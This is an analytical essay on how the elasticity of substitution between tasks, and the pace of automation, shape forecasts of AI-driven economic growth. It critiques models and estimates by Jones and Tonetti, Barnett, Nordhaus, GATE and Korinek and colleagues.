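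Once the gain is complete, output is permanently higher, but its growth rate falls to that of the remaining tasks. A gain of 50 percent equals about twenty years of ordinary growth at 2 percent. Because of the Baumol effect, growth could then be slower than before. If output in cognitive tasks had been growing by 4 percent a year and output in all other tasks by 1 percent, overall growth would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent.

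### Ninety-five percent and one hundred percent

Automating a much larger share of tasks changes the size of the gain but doesn't remove the limit. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines do 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity and can never do the other 5 percent. Their examples of work that might stay with people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The table uses the simple economy in which people initially did every task, with an elasticity of 0.3.

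| Share of work machines do | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 85 percent | 2.3 | 15 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99 percent | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100 percent | no limit | no limit |

In his May talk, Jones said that making 17 of a chain's 20 links (85 percent) infinitely strong can have modest effects. The table shows that this is true only if the people who used to work on those links stay idle, or if the other three links account for most of the cost. If all links cost the same and the workers move to the last three, output rises 15-fold even though tasks are strong complements.

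Part of the gain in the right-hand column has already happened. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge a list of essential tasks one by one, and estimated from its answers that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023. Going from 81 to 95 percent would leave people with 5 percent of tasks instead of 19, so each of those tasks would get almost four times as many workers. If machines then produced unlimited output on all the other tasks, total output would rise to about 8.5 times today's level. That is far less than 72-fold, but over 25 years it would add about 9 percentage points a year to growth. The estimate of 81 percent is rough, and the calculation assumes that people are equally good at all the tasks they still do.

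If automation stops at 95 percent of tasks, the economy eventually grows only as fast as people improve at the other 5 percent, plus any growth in the number of workers. Jones and Tonetti put that improvement at 0.5 percent a year. If every task is automated, output depends on machines, and people can keep adding more. Automating the first 95 percent makes the economy richer, but fast growth can last only if the rest is automated too.

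Forecasters disagree about whether that step will come soon. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at every task on Jones and Tonetti's list that growth requires. On this view, once people are no longer the weak links, the economy's growth depends on the speed of automation and the elasticity stops mattering. The formula supports the claim about elasticity, since the limit disappears at 100 percent automation whatever the elasticity. The date is much less certain. It assumes that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade. The post's evidence for that is mostly progress on cognitive tasks, which its author expects to carry over to physical ones.

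Growth can also last without full automation if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, halving the number of human tasks every ten years would give growth of about 10 percent a year.

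## Forecasts where the two elasticities get mixed

The 10 percent growth rate in the last calculation follows from a task elasticity and a pace of automation. Most published elasticity estimates are of the capital–labor elasticity, which does not determine either one. Forecasters often use it anyway, and four mistakes are common.

### Four mistakes

Most studies find a capital–labor elasticity below one, which implies that adding more of the existing machines achieves little. Some skeptics also conclude from this that AI cannot speed up growth much, but the estimates reflect the tasks that past machines could do, and AI may change which tasks those are. In the earlier example with a task elasticity of 0.5 and a thousand machines per worker, automating half of the remaining human tasks quadrupled output. An economist who studied firms' responses to small wage changes, with the set of automated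 tasks fixed, would have found a capital–labor elasticity of 0.5 both before and after that automation, so the estimate would not have predicted the rise in output.

Some optimists make the reverse mistake of taking a high elasticity as proof that nothing will limit growth. An elasticity measured on small changes can fall as the changes grow, because buyers usually start with whatever is easiest to replace.

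A third mistake is to use a capital–labor estimate as the task elasticity, when it is only an upper limit. This can raise the ceiling on output in the model and even turn capital and labor from complements into substitutes (an elasticity above 1). In the earlier economy, the task elasticity is 0.3 and reassigning tasks adds 0.4, so studies find a capital–labor elasticity of 0.7. If a forecaster enters 0.7 as the task elasticity in a model that also lets firms reassign tasks, the model counts reassignment twice and behaves as if the capital–labor elasticity were 1.1.

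People say that AI will "make capital a substitute for labor" without saying whether they mean in some tasks or all of them. In the task model, machines are already perfect substitutes for people in every task they do. If they do 95 percent of tasks and the task elasticity is 0.3, labor's share of income rises toward 100 percent as machines accumulate, but it falls toward zero if they can do every task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI enables capital to substitute for labor. This is a fair summary of models in which machines can do essentially all work, but it would mislead a reader thinking of AI that does only most of it.

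### Automating remote work

In 2025 Matthew Barnett estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much the US economy would grow if AI automated all remote work, defined as anything a person can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o model label the tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and it labeled about 34 percent of them as remote. Only about 13 percent of occupations had five most important tasks that were all remote.

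Barnett put this share into a CES function with two inputs, remote work R and all other work N:

Y = (0.34·R^ρ + 0.66·N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If R and N both start at 1, so does output. He then multiplied R by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers, and assumed that about half of the displaced people move to other work. Of every 100 workers, 34 lose their remote tasks and 17 of them join the 66 who do everything else, so N rises to 83/66, or about 1.26.

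His pessimistic scenario has an elasticity of 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. With a thousandfold increase in remote work, output is

1/(0.34/1,000 + 0.66/1.26) = 1.9

His optimistic scenario has an elasticity of 10, which makes ρ equal to 0.9:

(0.34·1,000^0.9 + 0.66·1.26^0.9)^(1/0.9) = 303

He describes these results as a doubling of the economy and a more than tenfold increase. The second figure is conservative, since the formula gives a 31-fold rise even when remote work increases only a hundredfold. Over a decade, a doubling would mean annual growth of just over 7 percent, and a tenfold rise would mean more than 25 percent.

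The table extends the calculation to other elasticities, with the same share of remote work and the same movement of workers.

| Elasticity between remote and other work | Output, remote work × 100 | Output, remote work × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 31 | 303 |
| 12.9 | 32 | 312 |

The last row uses the value Barnett got by fitting the function to US data since 2008. He says to take it with "a huge grain of salt" because the model isn't robust and covers a single country. The exact figure hardly matters, since any elasticity from 4 upward gives a similar forecast, but the forecast does depend on his broader claim that the elasticity is well above one.

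### What the pandemic measured

The main evidence for that claim comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many people also stopped working, which could account for most of the fall. Barnett reasons that if remote and in-person work were complements, such a sudden shift from one to the other would have reduced output far more.

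But the pandemic mostly changed where people did their tasks. A lawyer who reviewed contracts at the office in February reviewed them at home in April. The economy still got its contract reviews without having to substitute one task for another, so output would have held up just as well with a task elasticity of zero. The data therefore measure how easily a task moves from one place to another, which is closer to substitution within a task than between tasks.

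Two further problems bias the estimate upward. The tasks that moved home were the ones people could most easily do there, so their success is weak evidence about the other tasks. The US government also spent heavily to support the economy, and the fitted function doesn't account for that.

Barnett's second piece of evidence is the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, which he uses as a stand-in because remote jobs often require a degree. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most lie between 1 and 3, but that correcting for publication bias may put the true value near 4. Like the capital–labor estimates, these give only an upper limit on the task elasticity, because when graduates become plentiful, they can take over other workers' tasks.

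The pessimistic value of 0.5 is also borrowed. It is a common assumption about how households substitute between food and other goods, so it is a sector elasticity. He treats it as a lower bound, though the task elasticity could easily be lower. At 0.3, output rises by half instead of nearly doubling.

Barnett himself acknowledges that output statistics may have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. He also considers that the recession may have been mild because far more than 34 percent of tasks were suitable for remote work all along, and people went to the office because it made them slightly more productive. He says this explanation wouldn't change his conclusion, because a larger remote share also means a larger gain.

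That reply works for his pessimistic scenario but not for his optimistic one. If the remote share were 60 percent, the elasticity 0.5, and half of the displaced workers moved, output would rise about 4.4-fold. A tenfold rise at that elasticity would require a remote share of 75 percent. So a large automated set can make up for a low elasticity only if machines take over most of the economy's work.

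The 34 percent figure may still be too low as a measure of spending, because it counts every task equally. Barnett cites Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman's finding that 37 percent of American jobs can be done entirely from home and that these jobs pay about 46 percent of all wages. Using 46 percent as the share raises the pessimistic result from 1.9 to 2.6. His doubling is reasonable for an economy with a low task elasticity, but his evidence doesn't support the larger number he thinks more likely.

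### Accountants and bricklayers

In March 2025 a critic published a comment on the forecast, with a small model that has both an elasticity above 10 and a low ceiling on output. Buyers in the model treat its two products, accounting and bricklaying, as almost interchangeable, with an elasticity of 44. Remote work makes up 75 percent of an accounting firm's costs and 25 percent of a bricklaying firm's. Within each firm, remote and other work are almost perfect complements, with an elasticity of 0.01.

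The formula for combining plants gives the overall elasticity. Accounting starts with 34 percent of spending and bricklaying with 66 percent, so remote work receives 0.34 × 0.75 + 0.66 × 0.25, or 42 percent of the total. The variance of the two firms' remote shares is 0.34 × 0.66 × 0.5², or 0.056. Dividing this by 0.42 × 0.58 gives the weight on shifts in demand, 0.23. The overall elasticity is then

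0.77 × 0.01 + 0.23 × 44 = 10.1

An economist who observed a small fall in the price of remote work would find an elasticity of about 10, the same as in Barnett's optimistic scenario. Nearly all of that elasticity would come from customers switching from bricklayers to accountants.

Now suppose remote work becomes unlimited and free. Buyers switch almost entirely to accounting, and non-remote workers move there from bricklaying. Each unit of accounting still takes 0.25 units of non-remote work, and the economy has only 0.58 units. With nothing left to switch to, output stops at about 0.58/0.25, or 2.3 times its starting level. A CES function with a constant elasticity of 10.1 and the same starting shares responds almost identically to a small change in remote work, but its output rises 380-fold when remote work increases a thousandfold.

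The critic calls the model highly stylized, and buyers don't regard an audit as a replacement for a wall. The model shows that a low ceiling on output is possible, but not that it is likely. The ceiling also depends on how much human work remains in the product buyers switch to, which can't be inferred from the measured elasticity. In another version, where accounting needs only 1 percent non-remote work and the starting elasticity is 9.6, output rises about 50-fold.

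Large changes can also raise the elasticity, for example when machine work becomes cheap enough for firms to adopt a design that needs no human work. So although the critic's model removes the reason for believing the forecast of 300, it doesn't justify replacing that forecast with one of 2.3.

### Complements in the past, substitutes in the future

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Philip Trammell, coauthor of the survey of growth models, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel avoid the skeptics' mistake of projecting an old elasticity forward. They discuss the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich keep accumulating capital. That claim requires capital and labor to be substitutes, so that accumulation raises capital's share of income. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when the two were complements, but will be right about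 the future.

Besides the published estimates, they give two arguments that capital and labor were complements in the past. One is based on what inventors have worked on. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. Inventors have instead concentrated on saving labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input.

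The other argument rests on the roughly steady growth of the leading economies. If labor had not been a bottleneck, accumulating machines could have sustained growth without new technology, and each invention that helped machines make more machines would have permanently raised the growth rate.

Trammell and Patel say they expect the elasticity to change, so past estimates don't count against their forecast. They assume capital and labor become substitutes "once robots and computers are capable enough that labor is no longer a bottleneck." They expect labor's share of income to hold up or even rise if AI greatly raises productivity but people remain essential for some goods. The move from complements to substitutes is therefore a consequence of full automation, and the elasticity adds no separate evidence that full automation will happen.

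In a note added in January 2026, they define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work under this definition. On timing, they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25 percent chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100. They also argue that such machines would be so valuable that somebody will eventually build them.

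The phrase "close substitute" introduces the sector elasticity. Suppose people spend 1 percent of their income on things they want from other people, such as live concerts, and everything machine-made becomes 1,000 times cheaper relative to them. The human-made share of spending falls to about 0.001 percent if the elasticity between the two is 2, but rises to 24 percent if it is 0.5. Trammell and Patel recognize that their case depends on buyers not shifting their spending toward human-made versions, and they leave that question, which engineering alone can't settle, for a later essay.

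### How high the return on capital must stay

Even a capital–labor elasticity above one doesn't guarantee that labor's share will fall to zero. In a reply titled *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) distinguishes a rise in capital's share, which he finds plausible, from a rise all the way to 100 percent. The latter requires people to keep adding machines forever, which they will do only if the return on one more machine never falls below what owners need to earn.

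He calculates that hurdle by adding the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 percent a year, to the rate at which machines lose value through wear and obsolescence, which could be 30 percent a year for advanced AI hardware. At those rates, one more machine must earn 33 percent of its price every year, however many machines already exist.

In the earlier CES example with equal weights and an elasticity of 2, an extra machine adds more than 0.25 units of output a year no matter how many exist, because the ratio of output to capital falls toward a quarter as machines accumulate. If each machine costs one unit of output and the hurdle is 33 percent, people stop adding machines at about ten per worker, when capital receives 76 percent of income. With the same elasticity but a hurdle of 8 percent, they never stop, and capital's share approaches 100 percent.

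Albrecht thinks fast progress works against itself, because the improvements that make machines better at replacing people also make last year's machines obsolete. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the better or cheaper machines that cause obsolescence also lower the cost of a given amount of machine work. If 25 of the 30 points are obsolescence, an equivalent machine next year costs only 0.75 units, and 33 percent of that is just under 0.25. In the example, the hurdle that stopped accumulation in the first year has therefore disappeared by the second. If progress ends, so does obsolescence, and the hurdle falls to 8 percent of the price.

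Albrecht's other point holds up better. He calls easy substitution a "local condition," meaning it describes how income shares move from where the economy is now. The accountants and bricklayers are an example of how easy substitution can end. Labor could therefore receive 30 percent of income for a long time in an economy where capital and labor are substitutes, and Trammell and Patel say little about such a period. Albrecht doesn't claim to know how easily AI will replace workers. His main objection is that their conclusion needs several separate conditions to hold at once.

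### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus kept the two elasticities apart earlier than most. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021, tests whether information technology is about to cause an economic singularity, which he marked by growth of 20 percent a year. The revised draft (Nordhaus 2017) describes two routes to faster growth.

On the demand side, consumers may shift their spending toward fast-improving products, which requires a sector elasticity above one. Growth then rises toward the fast sector's rate but no further, because the products consumers buy aren't used to produce more of them. On the supply side, firms may replace labor with computers and software, which requires a capital–labor elasticity above one. Growth can then keep accelerating, because firms can use computers to produce more computers.

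His model gives output growth as

θ·(h + s·Y/K − δ) + (1 − θ)·n

where θ is capital's share of income, h is the yearly improvement in machines, s is the saving rate, δ is depreciation and n is the growth of the workforce. With an elasticity above one, θ approaches one, and the ratio of output to capital, Y/K, then rises at the rate h. Suppose that people save 20 percent of output, that Y/K is one third when θ nears one, and that machines improve by 10 percent a year. New machines then add about 7 percent to the capital stock in the first year, 13 percent a year after seven years, and 53 percent after 21 years.

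With an elasticity of 1.25 and the same rate of improvement, growth in Nordhaus's simulation takes about 70 years to become explosive from a normal starting point. Wages also rise faster and faster, even as labor's share of income falls toward zero.

To test the demand side, Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes across 89 categories of consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. A group of six information-technology categories, including internet services and telephones, gained share as their prices fell, but he found no consistent sign of a high elasticity within the group. The test assumes that rising incomes don't shift spending toward the products that are getting cheaper.

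For the supply side he ran six tests on American data that end between 2012 and 2015.

| What a coming singularity would show | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital–labor elasticity above one | Close to one, with no reliable difference | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | About 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014, far below the 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive, about a century away |
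| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up, mainly software and other intellectual property | Positive, over a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The estimate of a century comes from extrapolating linear trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. Rising at 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. More recent data barely change the date. Trammell and Patel report a capital share of up to 44 percent in American nonfarm business, and the remaining 36 points would take about 77 years at that pace.

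The projection assumes that the pace of automation will not change. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share depends on that pace, so it could stay level for decades and rise only after automation sped up. A trend from years of slow automation therefore can't show when that rise would begin.

The elasticity test has a similar problem. If tasks are complements, the capital–labor elasticity can stay below one until machines can do nearly all of them. Both a skeptic and somebody who expects full automation in ten years would therefore predict the result Nordhaus found, so it gives little reason to prefer either view. The best estimates have since moved further below one, but that is also consistent with both views.

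*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another supply-side route to infinite output in finite time, one that doesn't assume a capital–labor elasticity above one. The data that firms accumulate let them automate more, and the extra output pays for more capital. Both data and capital are needed for this result.

The productivity test is the most telling of the six, since faster growth is what forecasters want to predict, but it detects a singularity only once one has begun. Participants in a forum discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of recent data and a model with strong assumptions about technology. One of them still counted the results as evidence against an early singularity. The results do seem to be evidence against the claim that computers were already transforming growth by 2015, but they are much weaker evidence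 about AI systems that didn't exist then. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Nordhaus places rapid acceleration 100 years or more in the future, a figure he describes as a simple extrapolation.

He also writes that for better computers to bring about a singularity, AI would have to cover all human activities, including laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children.

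### Questions to ask of a forecast

When a forecast uses an elasticity, it helps to check which inputs it was measured between. Barnett's forecast depends on the elasticity between remote and other tasks, but his evidence concerns places of work, workers with and without degrees, and food. None of this evidence measures that elasticity directly, though each piece may set a rough limit on it.

Whether the set of automated tasks is fixed also matters, both in the data and in the forecast. A forecast in which AI takes on new tasks needs a separate estimate of how many and how soon.

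Almost all of the difference between results at low and high elasticities comes from assuming a greater abundance of remote work than any study has observed. If remote work doubled and nobody changed jobs, output in Barnett's formula would rise by 20 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 33 percent at an elasticity of 10. If remote work increased a thousandfold and half of the displaced workers changed jobs, output would be 1.9 times its starting level at the lower elasticity and 303 times at the higher one.

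## Growth as automation spreads: three models compared

Barnett's forecast treats the automation of one block of work as a single step, so it estimates the size of the gain but not its timing. Three recent models also specify how quickly machines take over further tasks, which is needed to forecast growth over time. All three treat tasks as complements, but their forecasts differ widely. With a task elasticity of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti find that growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075 in one simulation and becomes infinite before 2060 in another. In GATE, a model from Epoch AI with an elasticity of about 0.61, growth exceeds 20 percent a year when AI can do less than a third of all work. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 and find that GDP in 2030 could be 1.6 to 32 percent higher than without AI.

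### Automation in past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the past to set the pace of their forecast. They first ask how much automation contributed to American productivity growth, the part of output growth that more machines and more hours of work can't explain. Productivity growth in private business has averaged 1.2 percent a year since 1950.

The act of automating a task contributes nothing in their accounting. A firm hands a task to machines when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so on the day of the switch it saves no money. Suppose a contract review costs $30 whether a lawyer or a machine does it. If the machine then improves by 3.6 percent a year, the lawyer doesn't improve, and wages and the rental price of machines stay where they are, the review costs about $21 ten years later. The firm gains because the task now improves at the machine's speed. Productivity growth therefore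 has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from anything that raises productivity equally across all tasks. The rest comes from machines improving faster than that baseline, and it is proportional to the share of spending that goes to the tasks machines do.

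To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti start from the effectiveness of labor, which grew by 2.3 percent a year in the textbook two-input function. Automation raises it even if no worker improves, because workers crowd into fewer tasks. They use ChatGPT's estimates that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, which imply that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.3, this alone would have raised labor's effectiveness by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. That is slightly more than the whole increase, so the baseline is about −0.1 percent. Since capital received 35 percent of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to account for the observed 1.2.

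A baseline near zero is more plausible than it sounds because statisticians have already removed the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti argue that a graduate today is probably only slightly better at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950 was. Their figures are bounds, and they depend on the assumption that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labor as the average task that people still do.

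If firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks while machines and people improved as they really did, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent. Machines would have become very good at work on which buyers spent almost nothing. Productivity growth would have lost at least 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87 percent before rounding. For single industries, the division of tasks is frozen only from 1987, which leaves less time for growth to suffer. The loss is 57 percent for car making, 50 percent for retail and software, and 20 percent for computers.

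The 87 percent figure drops to 57 percent at a task elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The pace of automation matters even more. If firms automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the baseline would rise to 1.1 percent a year and the machines' advantage would shrink to 0.1 percentage points, so the method would no longer show that automation contributed much. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's answers the key weak link in their results. The direction of the finding seems safer than its size, because progress on a fixed set of complementary tasks must eventually lose its effect.

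### The loop between ideas and automation

The simulations of the future add research, which receives a fixed share of output and produces ideas. In the calibration that continues past trends, 1 percent more ideas makes machines about 4 percent more productive at their tasks and people 0.5 percent more productive at theirs. As machines' productivity rises relative to people's, more tasks become cheaper to automate. Workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, output rises, and the same share of a larger output buys more research. But each further percentage increase in the stock of ideas takes more research than the last, which works against this loop.

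Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the slower one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. Growth accelerates, but output per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. They also compare three long-run cases. In one, machines can eventually do every task. In another, people always keep a few percent of tasks, and in the third, the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero. The three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years.

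In the faster run, machines everywhere improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent after ten years and reaches 9.6 percent after twenty. Income becomes infinite in less than forty years unless some essential tasks always need people.

The simulation starts in 2020, but the American economy has not been on a path of 4 percent growth per person since then. So 2040 and 2060 make sense only as twenty and forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve like computers. If that began in 2027, growth would reach about 10 percent in the late 2040s.

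The figures have also changed between versions. In the slow run, output in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in January, 13 percent in March and 15 percent in slides that Jones showed in May. In the fast run, growth in 2040 rose from 9.6 percent in March to 13.0 percent in May. In July, Bayesian Investor discussed a version with the 13 percent figure and gave its task elasticity as 0.2. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth in this model, so some other input must have changed in a way that speeds it up.

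### When the loop runs away

Whether growth settles down or explodes depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call Φ. With their parameters, a permanent 1 percent rise in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent. Each extra percent of ideas eventually raises output per person by 2.86 percent, partly through better workers but mostly through better machines, and through the additional machines that a richer economy buys. Φ in the slow run is therefore a third of 2.86, or 0.95.

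Because Φ, at 0.95, is below one, any increase fed into the loop comes back slightly smaller, and growth converges to a steady rate of Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1 percent a year, the steady rate is 19 percent, which is surprisingly high for a forecast known for slow growth. But the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth in 2075 is still only 2.5 percent.

In the fast run, Φ is 2.06, so each boost feeds back about twice as large and growth has no steady rate. Jones and Tonetti approximate the time until output becomes infinite as 1/((Φ − 1)·g), where g is the starting growth rate. This formula gives 23 years for the fast run, but the full simulation takes about 40 because firms still have to automate the tasks that hold output back.

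Φ also has an approximate form that uses things one can try to measure:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Here x is the automation rate, the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate in a year, and σ is the task elasticity. To make the two disputed numbers easy to compare, the calculations use human improvement of 0.5 percent a year and output growth of 3 percent a year, including population growth.

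| Task elasticity | Φ if firms automate 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year | Φ if firms automate 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

At the historical pace, the elasticity determines whether Φ is above or below one. The January draft used 0.5, so it reported returns above the threshold. But crossing the threshold changes little for a long time. With Φ at 1.30 and growth of 2 percent, the shortcut puts the explosion about 170 years away, and it tends to underestimate the time. At the faster pace, Φ is well above one even if tasks are close to perfect complements.

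### Digital workers and very large investments

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) treats AI systems as additional workers, whose number grows as investors pay for more chips, better chips and better algorithms. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires AI to do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. They had expected complementary tasks to hold growth back more, and concluded that skeptics overrate Baumol effects.

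GATE's fast growth is less surprising when one separates the size of a gain from its speed. In the simple economy where people once did every task, the formula for free work implies that automating 30 percent of tasks at GATE's elasticity can raise output at most about 2.5-fold, provided that displaced workers move to the other tasks. Growth of 20 percent a year would use up that gain in five years, while spreading it over fifty years would add 1.8 points a year to growth. GATE grows fast because automation happens within a few years and moves on to new tasks before the limit from the old ones binds, so the result doesn't show that bottlenecks are weak.

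The default simulation has world output growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They added three optional features that make the model more cautious. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less. In the second, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. In the third, displaced workers never move to other tasks, which is more pessimistic than any historical experience suggests. With all three, growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about the fastest rate East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century, and becomes explosive around full automation.

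Potlogea and Ho are wary of adding more such features because at some point the modeler is just forcing the answer they want. This is a fair worry, but leaving features out can also produce fast growth. GATE has only one consumption good, so it has no Baumol effect between sectors.

In a rough calculation, an economy initially spends 80 percent of its money on products whose productivity grows by 20 percent a year and the rest on products that improve by 2 percent, with a sector elasticity of 0.5. Its growth falls from 16.4 percent to 13.1 percent after ten years and 9.2 percent after twenty. Adding a second good to GATE would therefore do little to prevent an early burst of growth, but would make it much harder to sustain. Whether GATE overstates growth for this reason depends on how unevenly AI spreads across industries, which a model with one good can't represent.

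The investment figures are a more serious problem. In GATE, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could do all their work, speeding up its arrival would justify huge upfront investment. When Potlogea and Ho let developers capture less of the value and made investors uncertain, the figure fell only to about 15 percent of world output.

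The GATE paper lists several possible reasons for the gap between actual investment and what the model calls for, including expected regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and investors who assume that the future will resemble the past. It treats the gap partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepts that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second possibility deserves more weight than the paper gives it, because investment builds the digital workforce in GATE, so an error in it carries directly into the growth forecast. If real investment is a small fraction of what the model calls for, AI will reach 30 percent of tasks later, and the same gain in output will also come later.

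GATE also understates growth in some ways. It leaves out growth in general productivity, which would raise its forecasts, and some AI researchers think AI systems will improve themselves faster than the model allows. Potlogea and Ho recommend moderate confidence, and find it hard to defend either a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of explosive growth this century.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues assume a pace of automation, rather than trying to explain it, and work out what follows. Each scenario consists mainly of assumptions about what share of human work AI can do, what share of that work people give it, how much it lowers the cost, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Multiplying the first two gives the share of work AI does.

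| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
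| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

An approximation in the paper splits the gain in the substantial scenario into four parts. Cheaper work adds 5.4 percent (12 percent times a cost saving of 0.45 in logarithms). Moving work from people to machines adds another 6.8 percent, because the displaced workers can do something else. That figure allows for one new human task for every four that AI takes over. Complementarity subtracts 2.0 percent, because the work that people still do becomes relatively scarce and expensive, and a higher cost of capital subtracts 1.5 percent. The total is about 8.6 percent, close to the published 8.3.

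The elasticity affects only the two subtractions. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 makes them 2.8 and 0.9 percent and changes the total from 8.6 to 8.4. When AI does a small share of the work, the drag from complementarity is slight, which is why the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 also hardly mattered in the earlier calculation for the extreme scenario.

The supply of capital matters more. If people can't quickly build the machines needed to take over a tenth of human work, existing machines become expensive. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price. If it rose by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent, and the average wage would fall 9 percent below its path without AI. If people could add any amount of capital at an unchanged price, GDP would be 43 percent higher and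 the average wage 30 percent higher.

Slow job changes reduce the GDP gain by about as much. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of workers in what the paper calls cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) are unemployed in 2030. Displaced workers are slow to find jobs in the growing occupations, which lowers the GDP gain from the 43 percent calculated earlier to the published 32 percent.

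The feedback between ideas and automation that drives Jones and Tonetti's simulations is very weak in Korinek and colleagues' model. AI raises GDP, which increases the research budget, but by 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Ideas accumulate slowly, and in this model they don't automate anything. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they probably understate this effect. Any speedup from AI systems that improve AI must already be included in the scenario's assumptions.

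The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model has no robots, so AI can do at most the 62 percent of human work that is cognitive. This caps output, though at a level the scenarios don't come near. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, everyone moved to the remaining jobs and the cost of capital stayed the same, output would be about seven times as high with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and four times as high with 0.3.

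### Elasticity or pace

The models differ in much more than their elasticities.

| | Jones and Tonetti | GATE | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task elasticity | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Displaced workers | Move to other tasks at once | Move at once, or never in the cautious version | Search for work, and many are unemployed in 2030 |
| Supply of capital | People invest 20 percent of output | Investors choose, and AI takes 24 percent of world output in the first year | Grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its price |
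| Pace of automation | Results from research, starting at a past rate | Results from spending on chips and algorithms | Assumed |
| Horizon | A century or more | Until AI can do all tasks | 2030 |

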